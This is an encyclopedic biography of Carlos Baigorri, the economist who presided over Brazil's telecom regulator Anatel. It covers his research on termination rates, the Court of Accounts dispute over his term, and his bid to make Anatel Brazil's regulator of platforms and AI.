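# Carlos Baigorri, economist and president of Brazil's telecom regulator Anatel (2022–2026)

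## Economics training and rise inside Anatel, 2006–2022

Carlos Manuel Baigorri is a Brazilian economist who was president of the Agência Nacional de Telecomunicações (Anatel), Brazil's federal telecommunications regulator, from April 2022 to 4 November 2026. He joined the agency in 2009 as a career official, ran several of its departments during the 2010s and entered its Board of Directors in October 2020. As president he argued that Anatel should become the country's regulator of artificial intelligence. He ran unsuccessfully for a senior post at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

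### Anatel and how it divides its work

Anatel licenses and supervises the companies that sell telephony, broadband and pay television in Brazil, and assigns the radio frequencies they use. Anatel's *Moldando a UIT para um futuro digital inclusivo*, a leaflet for Baigorri's ITU campaign, reports more than 346 million connections in the sector, 34 million of them 5G. The agency has 27 offices and more than 1,200 workers, including contractors.

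Congress created Anatel through the General Telecommunications Law of 1997 (Law 9,472) and gave it some independence from the government. According to *Parecer (SF) Nº 21, de 2020*, the Senate report on Baigorri's nomination to the board (Gomes, 2020), Anatel is formally linked to the Ministry of Communications but not subordinate to it, and it has financial autonomy and directors with fixed five-year terms. Brazil's president nominates the five board members, and the Senate votes on each by secret ballot after a public hearing.

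The board issues the agency's regulations and makes Anatel's final decisions on major licences and on appeals against penalties. Superintendents rank below the board, and each heads a technical department. Their staff monitor the market, prepare the files and make many of the initial decisions. Superintendents are usually career officials, who are permanent civil servants hired by public examination. An official who loses a superintendency returns to the regular staff and remains a civil servant. A seat on the board is a political appointment, even when it goes to a member of staff.

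### From the operators' association to the regulator

Baigorri, who was born in St. Louis, Missouri, took an economics degree at the University of Brasília in 2006. From May 2007 to December 2009 he was a sector information analyst at ACEL, the national association of mobile operators. He became a naturalised Brazilian in 2009, which later made him eligible for Anatel's board, where the law reserves seats for Brazilians. That same year he came first in Anatel's third entrance examination for specialists in telecommunications regulation and completed a master's in economics at the Catholic University of Brasília.

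Biographies disagree about when his telecommunications career began. Gomes dates it from the ACEL job in May 2007, but according to Anatel's official biography he has worked in the field since 2006, first as a consultant and then as an analyst for an association of mobile operators. He probably did some consultancy work in 2006, the year he graduated, before taking the salaried post. The ACEL job is the first with a firm date, so 2007 is the safer year to give.

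He kept studying and teaching after he joined the agency. Between 2010 and 2012 he taught undergraduate economics at the Catholic University and at two private colleges in Brasília, IESB and IBMEC. In 2014 he finished a doctorate in business economics at the Catholic University and a course in politics and strategy at the Escola Superior de Guerra, the defence ministry's college. Gomes also records that Baigorri won two first prizes for his academic work, one from the Finance Ministry's economic monitoring secretariat in the economic regulation category, and one from the Federal Council of Economics for a master's dissertation.

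### The study of mobile termination rates

Most of his known research concerns the mobile termination rate, the price that a caller's operator pays another operator for completing the call on its mobile network. *Remuneração das Redes de Telefonia Móvel no Brasil* (Silva, 2011) likens it to a toll. Around 2010, operators charged about 40 centavos a minute to complete a call on a mobile network and about 3 centavos on a fixed one, according to *Market power and welfare analysis of the mobile market in Brazil* (Botelho, 2011). Silva and Botelho were both Anatel officials. Many people in the sector blamed the high mobile rate for the price of calls from fixed phones to mobiles and between rival mobile networks.

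Baigorri took up the question in his master's dissertation, *Tarifa de Interconexão no Brasil* (2009), supervised by the economist Wilfredo Maldonado. In *Optimal mobile termination rate*, published in *Telecommunications Policy* in 2014, the two looked for the best level of the charge, using 2008 as the base year.

The traditional answer, which Silva takes from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, is that the rate should equal cost. Suppose an operator spends c₀ to start a call, c₀ to complete one, and c₁ to carry it from one network to the other. The whole call then costs c = 2c₀ + c₁. When the call ends on a rival's network, the caller's operator bears c₀ and c₁ itself and pays the rival the termination rate, a. Its own cost is

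c₀ + c₁ + a = c + (a − c₀).

Any markup the rival adds to its true cost c₀ therefore raises the price of calling its customers. People then make fewer calls than they would if prices followed cost, and in this model welfare is highest when a = c₀.

Julian Wright, an economist whose work Baigorri built on, found a reason to depart from that rule. Mobile operators compete for subscribers, and each new subscriber brings in termination fees from people who call from fixed phones. Competition pushes the operators to pass some of that income on as cheaper subscriptions, so a higher termination rate lowers the price of getting a mobile phone. Economists call this the waterbed effect. Cheaper subscriptions bring in people who had no mobile phone before, which benefits everyone with a fixed line because they can reach more people. In Wright's model, a rate above cost can therefore be better for society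 until everybody has a mobile phone, when the best rate falls back to cost.

Wright's version covered only the fees that fixed networks pay to mobile ones. According to Silva, Baigorri adapted it to Brazil by adding termination fees between mobile networks and letting operators charge different prices for calls within their own network and calls to a competitor, as they did in practice. He then rewrote the consumers' utility function and the operators' profit function to fit the two prices. The model places operators at the corners of a geometric figure (a triangle if there are three) and spreads customers along its edges. Each customer chooses between the two operators at the ends of an edge, and the closer one has an advantage. Baigorri solved this model numerically.

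To fit it to real data, he needed to know how strongly Brazilians reacted to call prices. He estimated this from the quarterly prices and traffic of four mobile operators from 2004 to 2008, using fixed effects and random effects, two standard statistical methods for data that follow several companies over time. Both methods showed that demand was elastic, meaning that a one per cent price rise cuts calling by more than one per cent. Silva thought the estimate good enough to use in his own simulations.

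With the model calibrated, Baigorri varied only the termination rate and compared the outcomes. He found that consumer surplus, the combined surplus of consumers and companies, and traffic each peak at a different rate. Botelho reports that the optimal rates were above cost. A regulator therefore has to choose its objective before setting the rate, and the traditional rule of pricing at cost may be wrong for some objectives.

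Baigorri completed the dissertation in the year he left ACEL, the association of the mobile companies that collected the fee. His result favored those companies. This does not prove bias, since the central mechanism comes from Wright's earlier academic work and Baigorri published on it again in 2014, when he was an Anatel superintendent.

Botelho, who had written with Baigorri on another subject, came to the opposite policy conclusion. He used a model by David Harbord and Steffen Hoernig in which people also benefit from receiving calls. A high termination rate discourages calls, so in this model it also harms the people who would have received them. Botelho estimated the marginal cost of a mobile call at about 13 centavos a minute in late 2009 and assigned half of it, about 7 centavos, to completing the call. In his simulations, cutting the 40-centavo rate towards that level raised welfare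 by between R$12 billion and R$40 billion, depending on the size of the cut and how much people value incoming calls.

The dispute depends on whether people value the calls they receive and on how many people still lack a mobile phone. Botelho's assumption about the value of incoming calls seems the more realistic, although his wide range shows how much depends on a value that is hard to measure. The number of people without a phone was falling fast. Silva counted more than 197 million mobile users in November 2010, more than Brazil's population. Many people had several lines and others had none, so the market was not quite saturated, but the argument for a rate above cost was weaker than in 2008, Baigorri's base year.

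### Cable television and the price of a licence

In August 2011 Baigorri, a regulation specialist who did not yet head a department, published a study of cable television with Botelho and Alexandre Henriksen, an economist at the Ministry of Justice. It appeared in *Radar*, a bulletin of Ipea, the federal government's economic research institute. Rules from 1997 capped the number of cable companies in each town and awarded the licences by auction. The auctions had raised R$391 million, but only about 270 of Brazil's more than 5,500 municipalities had cable service. At the time, Anatel wanted to abolish the cap and charge an administrative fee of R$9,000 per licence. A public prosecutor at the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits the federal government, had asked whether this would cost the treasury money.

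The three economists argued that the cap did harm beyond television, because a cable network can also carry broadband. They compared 411 municipalities and estimated this equation for the number of broadband customers, B:

ln B = −5.67 + 1.11 ln H + 0.50 ln Y − 0.25 ln P − 0.92 A + 0.30 C

H is the number of urban households, Y is output per person, and P is the price a provider pays to lease a line from another company. A equals one in the Amazon region, where networks are costly to build, and C equals one where a cable company operates. Because the equation is in logarithms, the last coefficient, 0.303, means that a town with a cable company would have about 35 per cent more broadband customers (e^0.303 − 1) than a town of the same size, income, region and line prices without one. According to the paper's calculations, if cable had reached every town where a company had applied for a licence,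 Brazil would have had about 500,000 more connected households at the end of 2009, an increase of 3 per cent.

The 35 per cent figure probably overstates cable's effect. Cable companies are likely to invest in towns where people already want broadband, for reasons that size and average income only partly capture. The paper also does not put a money value on the extra connections, so readers cannot compare them with the auction revenue that worried the prosecutor. It acknowledges that higher broadband take-up does not settle that question by itself.

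Their objection to the auctions is stronger. A company that pays heavily for a licence has less left to build a network and may try to recover the money through higher prices. Some bidders offered more than ten times the minimum price and later lost or gave up their licences. The paper treats this as a sign of the "winner's curse", where the winner is the bidder who has overestimated the licence's value.

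### Posts inside the agency

Baigorri got his first management job in January 2012, a little over two years after leaving ACEL. The dates below are from Gomes and Anatel's biography.

| Period | Post | Work of the office |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 – June 2013 | Head of the technical advisory office | Advises Anatel's president |
| June 2013 – December 2016 | Superintendent of competition | Follows markets and prices, and handles disputes between operators |
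| January 2017 – November 2018 | Executive superintendent | Helps the president coordinate the other departments |
| November 2018 – October 2020 | Superintendent for the control of obligations | Checks whether operators keep their commitments, and pursues those that do not |
| January – July 2020 | Substitute board member | Votes on the board while a seat is vacant |
| October 2020 – April 2022 | Board member | Votes on regulations, licences and appeals |

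Gomes lists these posts without crediting Baigorri with any particular decision, so they are better evidence of how quickly he rose than of what he achieved in each. The clearest record is of his work in the competition department. That post was also the closest to his research, and he held it longer than any other before the presidency.

In November 2013 he spoke to the Chamber of Deputies about the price of mobile calls. *Preços da telefonia móvel no Brasil* (Baigorri, 2013), his slides for the talk, begins with a legal distinction that limited what his department could do. Some services, such as the fixed telephony of the old concession holders, fall under a public regime, in which the company must serve everyone and charge a regulated tariff. Mobile telephony falls under the private regime, in which companies are free to set their prices, so a superintendent could not simply order cheaper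 calls.

Anatel had more influence over what operators charged each other. Mobile companies negotiated the termination rate among themselves, but Botelho notes that the agency set it by arbitration when they failed to agree. Official guidelines had called since 2008 for a rate in line with cost, and when Botelho was writing, the agency was consulting on a proposal to lower the rate in steps. Baigorri, whose own model had favoured rates above cost for some purposes, took over the competition department when policy was already moving towards cost-based rates. In September 2016 he sat on the examining board for *Visão Econômica da Análise de Impacto Regulatório* (Barros, 2016), a University of Brasília dissertation on the effect of cost-based cuts in interconnection prices on a fixed-line company.

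In January 2017 Baigorri moved from work on a single subject to the executive superintendency, which helps run the whole agency. In November 2018 he moved to the control of obligations, where the work is closer to auditing. It involves checking whether operators have kept promises, such as covering certain towns in exchange for frequencies or installing telephones in remote places. The caseload could be large. Between 2004 and 2008 Stanzani, an Anatel lawyer who managed parts of this work, dealt with a backlog of more than 4,000 proceedings against companies for breaches of their duties. Stanzani later reorganised the checks on mobile coverage so that companies that had kept their promises got their financial guarantees back sooner.

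The Portuguese version of the ITU campaign leaflet wrongly describes this post as superintendent of *fiscalização*, or inspection. Inspection is a separate department, with some 400 inspectors around the country whose work includes seizing uncertified equipment. Stanzani headed it from 2017 to 2019, so the job was taken when Baigorri changed departments in November 2018. Gomes places Baigorri in the control of obligations from that month until at least October 2020, and Anatel's official biography agrees. The error may come from loose translation, since English speakers would call the work of both departments enforcement.

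### On the board, 2020–2022

Baigorri first voted on Anatel's board as a substitute, filling a vacant seat from January to July 2020. Anatel keeps a list of three officials who can fill a vacancy until a permanent member arrives. The government had already nominated him for a full seat. The law on regulatory agencies requires relevant academic training and experience, which can be shown in several ways, including four years in a senior public post. Gomes found that Baigorri's years as a superintendent met the experience requirement. He took up his full seat in October 2020.

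A board member works largely through written votes. Stanzani, who became one of Baigorri's advisers, describes the adviser's job as studying the cases before the board and drafting proposed votes for him. The largest matter in this period was the 2021 auction of frequencies for 5G mobile networks. The rules of such an auction set how the spectrum is divided into lots, what a bidder must pay, and which places the winners must cover.

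In a campaign leaflet written to win him votes at the ITU, Anatel credits Baigorri with leading that auction. Its official biography of him does not mention the auction. He was on the board throughout 2021, so he was in a position to shape the rules, but the decision belonged to all five members and he did not become president until April 2022. It is reasonable to say that he took part, but the claim that he led the auction needs better support than a candidate's own publicity. Ten years earlier, he had argued in print that selling licences to the highest bidder takes money away from building networks.

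## The appointment as president and the dispute over its length, 2019–2022

Baigorri had sat on Anatel's board for a little over a year when Jair Bolsonaro, then Brazil's president, nominated him to lead the agency. The law allows board members a single term of five years. The government wanted to give him five years as Anatel's president on top of the time he had already served, which auditors at the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) considered illegal. The court closed the case in August 2024 without deciding who was right.

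### How Anatel fills its board

The Ministry of Communications normally starts an appointment by sending Brazil's president a memorandum naming a candidate, although no law gives it that role. The president forwards the name to the Senate in a formal message, and the infrastructure committee holds a public hearing and votes before the full Senate does. If the Senate approves, the president appoints the candidate by decree. After that, a member can lose the seat only through resignation, a final court conviction or disciplinary proceedings.

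Law 9,986 of 2000, as Congress amended it in 2019, sets the rules on term length. *TC 001.016/2022-9*, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU) file on the Baigorri case, quotes them in full. Board members serve five years and cannot be reappointed, unless they first filled a seat with two years or less left in its term, in which case they can then receive a full term. Anyone who fills a seat partway through a term serves only the remainder, so the exception allows at most seven years in total.

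Anatel's five seats have staggered terms, with one ending every 4 November. A seat's new term starts as soon as the old one ends, even if the government and the Senate take months to fill the vacancy, so a late appointment shortens the newcomer's time in office.

The ban on reappointment is meant to protect the members' independence. A 2016 Senate report on the bill that led to the 2019 amendments warned that directors who hope for another term may run the agency with that in mind.

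The 2019 law also changed how Anatel's president is chosen. Previously, Brazil's president picked one of the five sitting board members, who took on the presidency as an extra duty. Since 2019, the board has consisted of a president and four ordinary members (*conselheiros*). Anatel's president can now come from outside the board, and the government must tell the Senate which of the two posts it is filling. The dispute over Baigorri was about whether these changes made the presidency a separate office with its own five-year term.

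### The first nomination, 2019–2020

Baigorri's first seat had belonged to Aníbal Diniz, whose term ended on 4 November 2019. The nomination reached the Senate that month, according to the Senado Federal's *Mensagem (SF) n° 85, de 2019* (2019), the official record of its passage. It then stayed in the infrastructure committee for almost eleven months. The committee chose Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur on 16 October 2020, and he delivered his report the same day. Three days later the committee heard Baigorri and approved him by 14 votes to 1. The full Senate approved him on 20 October by 37 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions.

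The government published the decree on 27 October 2020, and Baigorri took office the next day. His term was to end on 4 November 2024. Because the seat's term had begun a year earlier, he could expect to serve only four years and one week.

### The second nomination, 2021

The term of Anatel's president, Leonardo Euler de Morais, ended on 4 November 2021, and substitutes ran the agency while the government looked for a successor. On 25 November the Ministry of Communications proposed Baigorri. Under its memorandum, he would have been president only for the rest of his existing term, until 4 November 2024.

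The General Secretariat of the Presidency returned this memorandum four days later, asking the ministry to correct a "material error" about the term. The new version, dated 8 December, gave him a five-year term, until 4 November 2026, with no reappointment. Bolsonaro signed the message to the Senate on 14 December. The Senado Federal's *Mensagem (SF) n° 92, de 2021* (2021) shows that the end date appears only in the attached memorandum, not in the message itself. The secretariat had at first attached the old memorandum by mistake, and on the night of 15 December it asked the Senate to replace it.

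In Brazilian administrative language, a material error is a slip such as a wrong number, which makes the term an odd description of this change. The first memorandum had derived the 2024 date from the telecommunications and agency laws, so the ministry seems to have changed its reading of them. The TCU's auditors also thought the ministry had reinterpreted the laws, and they found no explanation for this in documents from the time.

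In a second message, Bolsonaro nominated Artur Coimbra de Oliveira for the seat that Baigorri would have to resign. Coimbra was to serve the rest of its term, until November 2024.

### The case at the Court of Accounts

The TCU's auditors opened the case themselves. Their unit for water, communications and mining calculated that Baigorri could spend seven years on the board, and asked the court to stop the nomination before the Senate committee meeting scheduled for 15 February 2022. Walton Alencar Rodrigues, the minister in charge of the case (the TCU's judges are called ministers), refused. He saw no urgency because the committee had postponed its meeting, and he wanted to hear the government first.

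The Attorney General's Office (AGU), which represents the federal government in legal disputes, replied, but the auditors were not persuaded. They renewed their request when the committee put Baigorri on its agenda for 22 March, and this time Alencar Rodrigues suspended the nomination, by his own account on 21 March. After what he called a night's reflection, he replaced the suspension with a softer order dated 22 March, which let the nomination proceed as long as Baigorri's time as an ordinary member counted towards the five years.

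The full court endorsed the softened injunction on 23 March (Acórdão 591/2022). One minister, Jorge Oliveira, argued that the court should not have taken the case. The AGU appealed on 28 March.

The Senate went ahead with Baigorri's nomination in the meantime. The Senado Federal's page on *Mensagem (SF) n° 92, de 2021* records 20 votes in favour in the committee on 5 April. Two days later the full Senate approved him by 41 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions. Bolsonaro appointed Baigorri and Coimbra on 13 April. Coimbra's appointment ran until 4 November 2024, but Baigorri's decree had no end date and left the length of his term for the TCU to decide.

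### One office or two

The auditors initially relied on a 1997 decree that gave Anatel's president a three-year term, but they accepted the AGU's point that the 2019 law had overridden it. Both sides then agreed that a president serves five years, and disagreed only about whether Baigorri's earlier time on the board counted toward the five years.

The auditors relied on the words "members of the board". The five-year limit applies to all members, and the law counts the president as one, so someone who moves from an ordinary seat to the presidency remains on the board whose membership the law limits. The president needs the same qualifications as the other members, can lose office on the same grounds, and votes as they do, with no casting vote in a tie. Presidents already had their extra duties, such as managing the staff and chairing meetings, before 2019, when nobody doubted that they were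 ordinary members with an additional job.

On this reading Baigorri had to leave by 4 November 2024. The auditors also said the government could lawfully have promoted him by letting him keep his old seat and preside from it until 2024, while Coimbra took the vacant one until 2026. That would have preserved the pattern of one departure a year. Under the government's assignment of the seats, the auditors' limit meant both men would leave on the same day. The AGU complained that the injunction would disrupt the agency by forcing an early change of president, and the auditors answered that the government had itself caused the problem.

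The AGU argued that reappointment meant a return to the same post. Baigorri, it said, would resign from one post and enter another, with wider powers and higher pay (R$13,474.12 against R$11,263.53), and the Senate would examine him again, specifically for the presidency. The AGU also cited a precedent at Anvisa, the health regulator, where the government had moved a former director into the top job for the four years left in its term. The auditors replied that Anvisa was outside the case and that the TCU could look into such appointments later.

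They worried mainly about what the AGU's reading would permit in future. Someone could serve four years as an ordinary member and five as president, then fill an ordinary seat with two years left and use the exception for short remainders to get five more. That would make sixteen years on a board where the law appears to allow five. The AGU replied that the courts could treat such a manoeuvre as fraud, and that Baigorri, with less than two years on the board, was far from that situation. Jhonatan de Jesus, a minister who sided with the AGU's original position, gave a better answer by arguing that if each office is separate, the ban on reappointment applies to each, so a former ordinary member cannot become one again. This would prevent the sixteen-year case but still allow someone to serve five years in each office, ten in all.

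Oliveira made the most careful argument for two separate offices. The 2019 law amended the statutes of several other agencies, including Anvisa, to add a clause giving the head of the agency a five-year term. Oliveira reasoned that Congress does not write useless words, and that this clause would be useless unless it created a separate term, because the general rule already gave every board member five years.

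However, Congress did not put this clause into Anatel's statute. Oliveira acknowledged the omission and tried to overcome it by appealing to the purpose of the 2019 law, which was to make the agencies' rules uniform. Antonio Anastasia, another minister, doubted that the clause had this effect even in the statutes that contain it, because it refers back to the general ban on reappointment. He thought Congress had probably added it to give the post prominence.

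The auditors seem to have the better reading, at least for Anatel. The statute makes the president a member of the board and sets one limit for members, while the strongest evidence for a separate term comes from other agencies' laws. In August 2024, Cristina Machado da Costa e Silva, the chief prosecutor attached to the TCU, reported that the AGU had withdrawn its appeal and now accepted that time as an ordinary member counts towards the presidency.

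### Whether the court could decide

The AGU had also argued from the beginning that the TCU had no authority over the case. The Constitution lets Brazil's president choose the heads of agencies and the Senate approve them. The TCU assists Congress in overseeing the government, so it would be strange for it to overrule the Senate, which is part of Congress.

The auditors answered that the Constitution also allows the TCU to order the correction of illegal acts. In a nepotism case, the Supreme Court had upheld the TCU's power to review appointments. TCU minister Aroldo Cedraz had written in an earlier case about the mining agency that the TCU could intervene if a nominee plainly failed an objective requirement, such as having a degree. The auditors considered the length of a term equally objective. They questioned only the length of Baigorri's term, not his selection.

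Oliveira distinguished ordinary appointments, which a minister or official makes alone, from those that need the Senate's consent. He argued that reviewing the second kind means reviewing a political decision of the Senate. He added that the TCU's power to correct illegality concerns the use of public money and the running of public bodies, and does not make it responsible for upholding every law. A 2021 precedent supported his position. The court had refused to hear a complaint that a nominee to the land transport agency lacked the required experience.

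He also maintained that the Senate knew Baigorri's career and had deliberately approved a term until 2026. This is less certain than he made it sound. The memorandum before the senators gave that date, but the message they voted on did not, and when they voted the TCU's injunction allowed the appointment only with a shorter term. The senators clearly wanted Baigorri as president, but their vote is much weaker evidence of how long they thought he could stay.

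### The ruling of August 2024

On 7 August 2024, in Acórdão 1584/2024, the court held that it had no competence to examine the matter, cancelled the injunction and closed the case. Alencar Rodrigues, Anastasia and Vital do Rêgo were in the minority.

The ruling does not give a vote count. *TCU files process on mandates of directors of regulatory agencies*, a report by the energy news site Canal Solar, lists Jhonatan de Jesus, Cedraz, Augusto Nardes and the substitute minister Marcos Bemquerer as supporting Oliveira, which suggests a vote of five to three. The report also puts Anastasia in the majority, but this must be a mistake because his written vote fully supports Alencar Rodrigues.

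The majority's decision on competence meant that the court never voted on the length of the term. Several participants had nevertheless put their views in writing, and they arrived at different dates:

| Who | How they counted | End of the presidency |
|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and Jhonatan de Jesus | A separate five years for the presidency, from 5 November 2021 | 4 November 2026 |
| The auditors and the chief prosecutor | Five years on the board, from the start of his first seat's term on 5 November 2019 | 4 November 2024 |
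| Alencar Rodrigues and Anastasia | Five years on the board, from the day he took office, 28 October 2020 | Late October 2025, with up to six months for a transition |
| Vital do Rêgo | Five years on the board for future appointments, but no change to those the Senate had already approved | 4 November 2026 |

Three of these five ministers thought the law limits a person to five years on the board, whatever posts that person holds. One of the three, Vital do Rêgo, would still have let Baigorri stay until 2026 because he did not want to disturb what the Senate had approved. That made three of the five who would have let him stay, so Baigorri might well have kept his full term even if the court had taken the case.

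The question also remained open for other agencies. Canal Solar noted that a ruling in the auditors' favor could have affected Sandoval Feitosa, the head of the electricity regulator Aneel. At Oliveira's suggestion, the TCU sent its decision to the leaders of both chambers of Congress so that they could consider whether the law needed a clearer limit.

The ruling also left the length of Baigorri's own term unsettled, because his decree tied it to a decision that the TCU had declined to make. It is unclear whether the government later issued another act setting the end date. Most likely, the seat's ordinary calendar applied once the injunction was no longer in force. Under that calendar, the five-year term began on 5 November 2021, the day after Euler de Morais's ended, and ran until 4 November 2026, the date in the ministry's second memorandum and the day Baigorri left.

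Baigorri's terms on the board officially ran for seven years, from November 2019 to November 2026. He served about six of those years as a full member, because the Senate did not approve his first nomination until October 2020. He was president for about four years and seven months, because the post had no permanent holder for the five months before his appointment. If the five-year limit covers both offices, he exceeded it whether his board service is counted as six years or seven.

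## Public positions as president on platforms, AI and the blocking of X

As president of Anatel, Baigorri wanted the agency to regulate more than telecommunications, and he proposed it as regulator of digital platforms and artificial intelligence. On 22 August 2023 he told senators that Congress had created Anatel to bring people fixed telephones and payphones, which nobody wanted any more. The transcript of that hearing, Senado Federal's *32ª Reunião da Comissão de Serviços de Infraestrutura* (2023), also records that Anatel had hired researchers from the University of Brasília to help it rethink the law. In 2024 a Supreme Court order to block the social network X made him known well beyond the telecom industry, although the court, not Baigorri, had made the decision.

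### The claim to regulate platforms

Bill 2630 would have set rules on the responsibility and transparency of social networks and other large internet services. By May 2023 it was before the Chamber of Deputies, and nobody had settled who would enforce it. *Nota técnica nº 001/2023*, by the federal prosecutors' association ANPR, describes the rival proposals. Some wanted a new autonomous authority, while others wanted to extend Anatel's role to platforms. The Brazilian bar association proposed a self-regulation body run by the platforms, an advisory role for the Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), and a new digital policy council that could punish companies.

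Baigorri made the case for Anatel on 18 May 2023, at a University of Brasília seminar. According to Anatel's press release, he said that the agency had the capacity and maturity to enforce whatever Congress approved, because it already worked in "practically all the links in the chain" of the digital economy. He then went through the chain from the ground up:

| Link | What Anatel already did there |
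|---|---|
| Towers and cable trenches | Applied its competition rules and the national law on antennas |
| Network equipment and users' devices | Certified them, with checks on physical safety and cybersecurity |
| Networks | Regulated traffic routing and numbering |
| Telecom services | Enforced rules on consumer rights and accessibility |
| Users' conduct on the network | Restricted abusive telemarketing |

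Platforms are not telecom companies under Brazilian law. Article 61 of the General Telecommunications Law treats an internet application as a "value-added service", which runs on top of a telecom network, and gives its provider the same rights and duties as any other user of that network. Article 4 obliges users to use networks properly, and Anatel had already relied on it against telemarketing companies. Baigorri argued that social networks have the same duty, which would bring them closer to Anatel's authority.

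The comparison with telemarketing holds only in part. A company that makes huge numbers of automated calls burdens the network and the people who answer. A false post takes up no more capacity than a true one, so it is hard to call it improper use of a network. Baigorri accepted that Bill 2630 would add to Anatel's powers, but his argument makes the addition look smaller than it was. Enforcing the bill would have required Anatel to judge how platforms handle what people publish, and nothing in the table gave it experience of that.

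Others cared more about how open the regulator would be. In *Contribuições para a Consulta do CGI.br sobre Regulação de Plataformas Digitais* (2023), Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, cited its call for autonomous institutions in which the public could take part. It was responding to a consultation by CGI.br, whose members come from government, business and civil society. *Sistematização das contribuições à consulta sobre regulação de plataformas digitais* (Cappi and Oms, 2023) records that Baigorri belonged to the working group in charge of the consultation. In *Análise preliminar do Projeto de Lei nº 2630/20*, the data protection authority, ANPD, examined how the bill might affect its own powers.

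At the August hearing, Baigorri denied that Anatel was a "black box". He pointed to its public consultations and its Advisory Council, where Congress, the government, companies, users and civil society have seats. These partly meet the demand for participation, but the council only advises the board.

He also told the senators that Brazilians already treated Anatel as the digital regulator. People called it when someone cloned their WhatsApp account, the Federal Police came to it after hackers broke into a justice minister's Telegram, and the Supreme Court turned to it to get a site blocked. He took this as recognition of the agency's maturity. These examples are better evidence that Anatel is well known and can reach every network operator, which is useful for carrying out decisions but does little to show who should make them.

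Five days earlier, on 17 August, he had made a similar offer to the Chamber's economic development committee. He said Anatel was ready to regulate platforms if the law gave it the job, according to *Anatel* (2023), a note on the hearing by the law firm TozziniFreire. The committee was discussing Bill 2768 of 2022, which named Anatel as the supervisor of how platforms organise and run their services. That role was closer to the market regulation he had done as superintendent of competition.

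The Chamber did not vote on Bill 2630 in 2023. The IAB (2023), a lawyers' institute that supported the bill, blamed an alliance between large technology companies and the far right, which had attacked the text as censorship. In April 2024 the Chamber's speaker, Arthur Lira, set the text aside and announced a working group to start again.

Baigorri kept arguing for rules on platforms. In June 2024 he told a debate in the Chamber that social networks should have to verify accounts routinely instead of selling verification as a product. TeleSíntese's *Plataformas digitais* reports that he suggested legislators could adapt the law on prepaid mobile phones, which requires buyers of a prepaid line to register their identity. The proposal would make it easier to trace people who break the law online, but it would also require platforms to hold identity data on nearly all their users, including those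 with good reasons to stay anonymous.

### The case for Anatel as AI regulator

Bill 2338, introduced in the Senate in 2023, sorts AI systems by risk and places heavier duties on the riskier ones. Its first version called for a central "competent authority" but did not name one. Anatel and the ANPD both wanted the role. The Rio Times reported, while Rodrigo Pacheco was president of the Senate, that Baigorri claimed Anatel was ready to regulate AI and spoke of the technology's potential to raise productivity responsibly.

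He developed the institutional side of the argument before the Chamber's communications committee on 8 November 2023. In his slides, *Planos de atuação para regulação e estratégias do setor de telecomunicações* (Baigorri, 2023), he said that Anatel's structure could absorb new powers and that the agency only needed to refill its vacant posts. He described Anatel as a state body that had kept developing under governments of different views, and as the only regulator with more than 700 inspectors around the country. That figure probably covers all staff outside Brasília, because at the Senate in August he had changed "inspectors" to "staff" and said that half of the total of about 1,400 were based outside the capital.

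According to the same slides, Anatel was already training its staff in AI, had set up an internal forum to govern the AI tools it built, and had an agreement with UNESCO to study how Brazil was applying UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. It was also due to host the first Mercosur meeting on a joint AI strategy. Baigorri linked AI to telecommunications by arguing that AI depends on connectivity and would be part of 6G networks from the design stage.

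He was much less specific about the risks of AI. In the slides, he promised "ethical, safe and responsible" use of AI without naming a particular harm. The dangers he described to senators in August, such as fraud, stolen personal data and unsupervised children online, were general to the internet. This left a gap in his case because Bill 2338 was built around risk, and a candidate for regulator would be expected to say which risks it meant to control.

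Anatel's fullest statement on AI regulation came from Abraão Balbino e Silva, its executive superintendent, who represented Baigorri at a Senate hearing on 24 October 2023. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), he warned that if Brazil did not develop its own AI, it would suffer from the biases of other countries' systems. He wanted a law of general principles with transparency rules, and cautioned against banning uses of data before regulators understood the technology. He also argued that Brazil could not create a capable regulator in a year, because a regulator needs autonomy, skilled staff and many years to build a working culture. He said existing bodies already had the power to deal with problems such as deepfakes.

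This argument against a new body helped every established regulator as much as Anatel. Balbino e Silva did not ask the senators to put Anatel above the others.

Miriam Wimmer, a director of the ANPD, argued at the same hearing that her authority was the natural choice because the data protection law and Bill 2338 had much in common. Both gave people a right to an explanation and review of automated decisions, and both relied on impact assessments and security incident reports. The ANPD also had nearly three years' experience of applying one law across the economy alongside specialised regulators. Under her proposal, a central authority would interpret the AI law, while bodies such as Anatel and the central bank would write rules for their own sectors.

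Rodrigo da Silva Ferreira, the data protection officer of Brazil's mint, disagreed with both candidates' premise. He thought any central authority would duplicate the work of sector regulators, because the risks have little in common. The danger with a self-driving car is a traffic accident, which a faulty sensor can cause without any AI, while the danger with credit scoring is discrimination. He considered coordination between regulators a job for elected politicians.

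Wimmer's argument for giving the ANPD a central role was the stronger one. Most of what Bill 2338 required of a regulator resembled data protection. Anatel's inspectors and regional offices check antennas, equipment and radio signals, whereas an AI system can be audited from anywhere. Anatel's advantage was its independence. Wimmer conceded that the ANPD would need the same guarantees of autonomy as the regulatory agencies before it could take on more work. But the government could grant those by law, and in September 2025 it turned the ANPD into a full agency.

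The ANPD had meanwhile shown that it could act on AI under its existing powers. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI. Congresso em Foco reports that the agency set a daily fine of R$50,000 for noncompliance.

Successive versions of the bill increasingly favoured the ANPD. On 24 April 2024 Eduardo Gomes, the senator who had reported on Baigorri's first nomination to the board, proposed that sector regulators, including Anatel, work under a coordinating authority. The ANPD (2024) welcomed this as a "hybrid" system in line with its own ideas. In June one of its directors, Arthur Sabbat, tried to reassure the other regulators. He told TeleSíntese that if the ANPD became the coordinator, it would take no initiative without hearing them.

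The bill the Senate passed in December 2024 makes the ANPD the coordinator of a new national system for AI regulation (SIA). Sector regulators keep their powers in their own fields, and the ANPD is also the "residual" regulator, covering activities that have no regulator. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025) examines a tension in this design. The coordinator can set parameters that sector regulators must follow when they write their own rules, so its power depends on how detailed those parameters are. In its *Nota pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de IA*, CGI.br accepts the ANPD as coordinator but insists that the system respect the other agencies' legal powers.

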